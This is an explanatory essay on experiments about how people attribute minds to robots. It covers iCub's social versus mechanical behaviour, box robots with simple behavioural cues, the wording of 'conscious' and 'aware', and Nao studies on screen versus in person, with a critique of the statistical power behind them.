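The researchers doubt that people took a human-like body as a sign of a mind. They argue that the descriptions already included such signs, like expressing emotions and trying to avoid damage, so the body probably mattered for some other reason, perhaps a bias towards whatever looks like us. But about four in ten of the people whose tables included the body had no row for emotion expression, because the other six rows came from ten remaining features. These people could have assumed that a being with a human-like body would also express emotions. The researchers have published their data, so anyone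 could check whether the body mattered less to people who did have that row.

People may also read more into the word "emotion" than the researchers intended. The tables in the conjoint experiment listed only whether a being expressed emotions, not whether it felt any. The large effect of emotion expression could still come partly from people who concluded that the being had feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI companions that recognise and express emotions may make people think of sentience, while AI agents that do tasks on their own may make them think of autonomy. They separate the two ideas in their experiments by describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

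### The same robot, friendly or mechanical

A person in a room with a robot can see what it does instead of reading about it. Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and their colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology put people in a room with iCub, a humanoid about 1.1 metres tall with a human-like face and cameras for eyes, for a 2022 study. Each participant sat with iCub and watched three two-minute videos of animals, according to Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*.

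With some participants, iCub introduced itself, asked their names and made eye contact. It laughed at funny scenes and sounded impressed by beautiful ones. With others, it beeped and ignored them, and the researchers disabled its eye cameras so that it couldn't make eye contact.

Before and after the videos, participants saw 34 scenarios, each a series of three pictures of iCub doing something, and chose which of two sentences better described each one. When iCub picked up a tool, for example, the options were that it "grasped the closest object" or "was fascinated by tool use". People who had met the friendly iCub were more likely to switch from mechanical descriptions to ones that mentioned thoughts or feelings, while those who had met the beeping one kept to mechanical descriptions.

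The robot's body was the same in both conditions, so its shape can't explain the difference. But eye contact, which is partly a matter of how a face looks, changed along with the greeting and the laughter. The study can't show which of these had the effect, and Live Science doesn't report how many answers changed.

Live Science's headline also overstates what the test showed. Datteri (2025) points out that, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, people can use beliefs and desires to explain what a robot does without thinking that it really has any. A chess player might say that a computer "wants" to trade queens without making any claim about its inner life. Participants in the iCub study had only two sentences to choose from, and after hearing the robot laugh at a film, they may have chosen "fascinated" simply because it seemed the better description. According to Datteri, few experiments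 have directly studied whether people believe that robots really have minds.

Marchesi and Wykowska told Live Science that they couldn't easily predict how people would respond to a robot that looked less human. Laughter may have this effect only when it comes from something with a face.

### Boxes on wheels that seem to have a self

Researchers can easily give a box-shaped robot simple behaviour, though human-like behaviour is harder. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) filmed small robots that were little more than boxes on wheels. They chose these because a human shape might already make people see a mind, which would reduce any effect of behaviour. The instructions called the robots "entities" and avoided the word "robot".

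The researchers ran five online experiments, each with 80 people in the UK. Every participant watched five short videos of each of two robots, one marked with a triangle and the other with a square. The robots moved around some cardboard cubes, and one behaved in a way that might suggest it had a self. Participants then rated both robots from 0 to 100 on questions about agency and experience, and on other scales such as likeability and intelligence.

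The effect sizes below come from the published test statistics. Each person rated both robots, which tends to make *d* larger.

| Robot with the cue | Comparison robot | Agency of robot with the cue | Experience of robot with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a cube along | Stops when it touches the cube | Lower (*d* = 0.33) | No significant difference |
| Always stops between two neighbouring cubes | Stops beside other cubes | Higher (*d* = 0.47) | Higher (*d* = 0.36) |
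| Takes the short route | Takes the long route | Higher (*d* = 0.26) | No significant difference |
| Takes a better route the second time | Doesn't learn from the first attempt | Higher (*d* = 0.65) | No significant difference |
| Stays among cubes of one colour | Crosses between colours | Not analysed | Not analysed |

Only three of the five experiments fit the consistent pattern that Pohl and colleagues describe, in which any one of the cues made people more likely to attribute a self to a robot. In the first experiment, people instead gave higher ratings to the robot that stopped, apparently because bumping into things seemed mindless. In the last, participants didn't notice the intended difference, so the researchers did no further analysis.

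The evidence is also much stronger for agency than for experience, which rose significantly in only one experiment. A robot that learns a route can therefore seem better at planning without seeming any more able to feel. In the third experiment, agency ratings averaged 53 out of 100 for the box that took the short route and 48 for the other. We can't compare these ratings directly with those in Ladak and colleagues' survey, which asked different questions, but they suggest that people will credit a machine with some agency even if it doesn't have a human shape.

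People also drew conclusions that went beyond what they had seen. Neither robot in the second experiment touched a cube, yet participants thought the one that stopped in the gap was better able to affect its surroundings. Pohl and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which people assume that someone attractive is also intelligent. If looks work the same way, giving a robot eyes could raise its ratings for self-control, even though eyes have little to do with it.

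Neither study shows whether behaviour counts more than looks, because the iCub experiment used one humanoid and Pohl and colleagues used only boxes. To compare the two, a researcher would have to make a humanoid and a box behave in the same two ways. Even then, the result would depend on the behaviours chosen, since laughing at a film is a bigger change than taking a shorter route.

### "Conscious" and "aware"

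The effect of behaviour on the ratings also depends on what researchers ask. In Longin and colleagues' written scenarios, more responsive behaviour raised ratings of both consciousness and awareness, but even a highly responsive AI seemed less conscious than a barely responsive human. The gap between humans and AI was smaller for awareness, though according to Exame, humans still got higher awareness ratings when both were highly responsive.

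Centrum.cz's *Kde lidé dělají čáru mezi člověkem a umělou inteligencí?* reports that the five experiments belonged to two preregistered studies, meaning the researchers committed to their plans in advance. According to SciTechDaily, one group read about humans and another read the same scenarios about AI. The second group gave the AI low ratings for consciousness even without a human in the story, whose presence might have made the AI look mindless by comparison.

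The paper's title attributes the gap to "essentialism", the idea that people judge consciousness by what something is, but there is a simpler possible explanation. SciTechDaily reports that participants rated how conscious or aware the protagonist was of its surroundings, and someone who hardly reacts to a noise should get a low rating on that. If such a person still seemed more conscious than a highly responsive AI, many participants may have been judging instead whether the protagonist was conscious at all. We already know that people are conscious, however inattentive they are, while the story is our only evidence about an unfamiliar AI. People could reason this way without believing that machines lack some essential ingredient.

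*Just aware enough* (2026) notes that writers sometimes use "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably when discussing biological systems. Neuroscientists often treat awareness as one part of consciousness, its contents, and distinguish it from wakefulness. The paper also mentions the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feeling of being in a state, and access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning, speech and action. A machine that avoids obstacles plainly uses information about its surroundings, but whether it feels anything while doing so is a separate question, and the one that matters for perceived consciousness.

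People's answers about awareness can also depend on what other questions they see. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, a preprint with a similar design, reports four studies with 719 people in the UK. The more closely humans and machines responded to their surroundings, the more aware they seemed. But when participants also rated consciousness, highly responsive machines seemed less aware than equally responsive humans. Seeing the word "consciousness" may have made people take "awareness" to mean more than detecting things.

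### How a word could hide or exaggerate an effect of looks

None of these experiments showed participants a body, so we can't tell from them whether a humanoid would narrow the gap. But they show how an experimenter could reach opposite conclusions about looks by choosing a different word. Suppose one group sees a box, another sees a humanoid, and each rates what it saw from 0 to 100.

| Question (invented numbers) | Box | Humanoid | Standard deviation | Effect size (*d*) |
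|---|---|---|---|---|
| How aware is it of its surroundings? | 35 | 50 | 20 | 0.75 |
| How conscious is it? | 6 | 9 | 12 | 0.25 |

A study would need about 30 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result on the awareness question, but about 250 per group on the consciousness question. A researcher who asked 60 people per group how conscious the robot was would probably find no significant difference and might conclude that looks don't matter, even though the humanoid changed people's opinions about what the robot could detect.

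A researcher who asked about awareness could make the opposite mistake and conclude that a human shape makes robots seem more conscious, even if people gave the humanoid 15 extra points mostly because they assumed its eyes could see.

The word "conscious" can also exaggerate an effect if a robot looks so human that some viewers take it for a person. Suppose people rate humans at 90 for consciousness and machines at 10. If a fifth of viewers mistake an android for a human, its average consciousness rating rises by 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, although nobody thinks machines are any more conscious than before. If the ratings for awareness are 85 and 70, the same mistake adds only 3 points. This is another reason to tell participants that they are looking at a robot, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they showed photographs of real people.

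Questions that combine experience and awareness are even harder to interpret. Gray and colleagues' description of consciousness covered both, so some respondents could have been thinking of experience and others of awareness. Researchers could ask one group whether a robot notices what is around it and another group whether it feels anything, so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

### On a screen and across a table

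Most of the experiments on looks used pictures or videos. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tested whether effects they had found online would also appear when people met the robot in person. All three experiments used Nao, a small humanoid, and varied its description, its behaviour, or both, but not its looks.

In the first experiment, 110 people recruited online saw a picture of Nao with a description that suggested either a lot of mind or very little. The researchers excluded 33 who failed attention checks. Among the remaining 77, those who had read the high-mind description rated Nao's mental capacities clearly higher on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.76).

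The second experiment used videos of Nao playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three poles. The social version waved, nodded, looked back and forth between the player and the game, used the word "we" and said it really enjoyed playing. The other version looked only at the game, repeated the same phrases and told the player they were the 27th person to play. Sixty-two people passed the attention checks. The social version averaged 2.39 and the other 1.79 (*d* = 0.82).

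This second result is less secure than its p-value of 0.002 suggests, because 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed a check. Participants watched their robot's first video before answering the initial checks, so the video could have influenced who passed. If the dull robot's video caused more of the easily bored viewers to fail, for example, the two remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

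In the third experiment, 100 students at Uppsala University read one of the two descriptions and then played the game with a real Nao, which behaved in one of the two ways. A technical fault reduced the sample to 99, with about 25 people in each of the four groups.

| Average mind rating in person, 1–5 | Low-mind description | High-mind description |
|---|---|---|
| Non-social behaviour | 2.15 | 2.48 |
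| Social behaviour | 2.47 | 2.54 |

Wallkötter and colleagues analysed the mind ratings together with moral concern for the robot and a measure of how human-like it seemed. They found no significant effect of the description (p = 0.53) or the behaviour (p = 0.34). Moral concern hardly differed between the two descriptions, averaging 5.12 and 5.13.

### Was the third experiment large enough?

The mind ratings moved in the expected direction. Averaged over the other factor, they were 0.19 points higher with the high-mind description and 0.19 points higher with social behaviour. Each difference is about 0.24 standard deviations, less than a third of the size of the effects found online. The 95% confidence interval for each is roughly −0.1 to 0.5 points, so the true effect could be zero or moderately large.

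The researchers calculated that 73 people would be enough to detect what they called a conservative, moderate effect. But for a comparison of two groups on a single rating, the value they used converts to a *d* of about 0.77, nearly the same as the effect they had found online. The experiment was therefore well suited to detecting an effect only if it was about as large as the online one.

| True effect in the room (*d*) | Approximate chance that a simple comparison of 99 people's mind ratings finds it |
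|---|---|
| 0.76, as with the online description | 96% |
| 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.24, as in the observed ratings | 22% |

So the third experiment is good evidence that any effect in person is smaller than those online, but it could have missed a smaller effect. The researchers would have needed about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24.

It is also uncertain whether the effects were smaller in the room. An effect can be significant in one experiment and not in another without differing significantly between the two. When Wallkötter and colleagues combined the data from the experiments, neither the effect of the description (p = 0.069) nor the effect of behaviour (p = 0.107) differed significantly between the screen and the room. They call their explanation tentative and recommend a larger study.

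### What else changed between screen and room

Their explanation is that meeting a robot gives people many more clues to its mind, so any one clue counts for less. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People online had the description on the same page as the questions, whereas people in the laboratory read it and then played a game before giving their ratings. By then they may have forgotten much of the description, or come to trust their own experience of the robot more.

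The participants were different too. The researchers say they can rule out age, gender and familiarity with technology as explanations, because these didn't correlate with the mind ratings. But students who volunteer to meet a robot may differ from paid online workers in other ways. The researchers also doubt that the game distracted people, since those who took longer over it didn't give significantly different ratings. But time is a poor measure of attention to the robot, since someone could also be slow because they found the game difficult.

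The iCub study shows that behaviour can matter when people meet a robot in person. Its result may differ from the Nao study's partly because its two conditions differed more. The mechanical iCub ignored people and beeped, whereas even the non-social Nao talked to participants, pointed at the poles and helped them solve the puzzle. Marchesi and colleagues also tested the same people before and after they met the robot, which makes a change easier to detect.

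A robot's physical presence may also change how much of a mind people see in it. In the combined data on behaviour, Nao got higher ratings in person than on video (p = 0.012), but the data on descriptions showed no such difference (p = 0.67). In the pretest in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, by contrast, people were less likely to attribute mental states to a lifelike android when they saw it in person.

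A robot's looks could matter more or less in person than on a screen. A photograph shows little besides the robot's body, so it may exaggerate how much the body matters to someone who can also hear the robot and watch it work. But looks could matter more in person because the body stays in view throughout a meeting, while people may forget a description. Height is also much easier to judge in person, so Crowell and colleagues, who compared Nao with the taller PeopleBot on video, might have found a different result with the robots in the room.

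An experiment to settle this would show some people either a humanoid or a box on a screen and have others meet one of the same machines in person, with the same instructions and questions for everyone. If a human shape raised ratings by 0.5 standard deviations on a screen and half as much in person, researchers would need about 2,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. Half of them would have to meet a robot, and at 25 minutes each, as in Uppsala, those meetings would take more than 400 hours.
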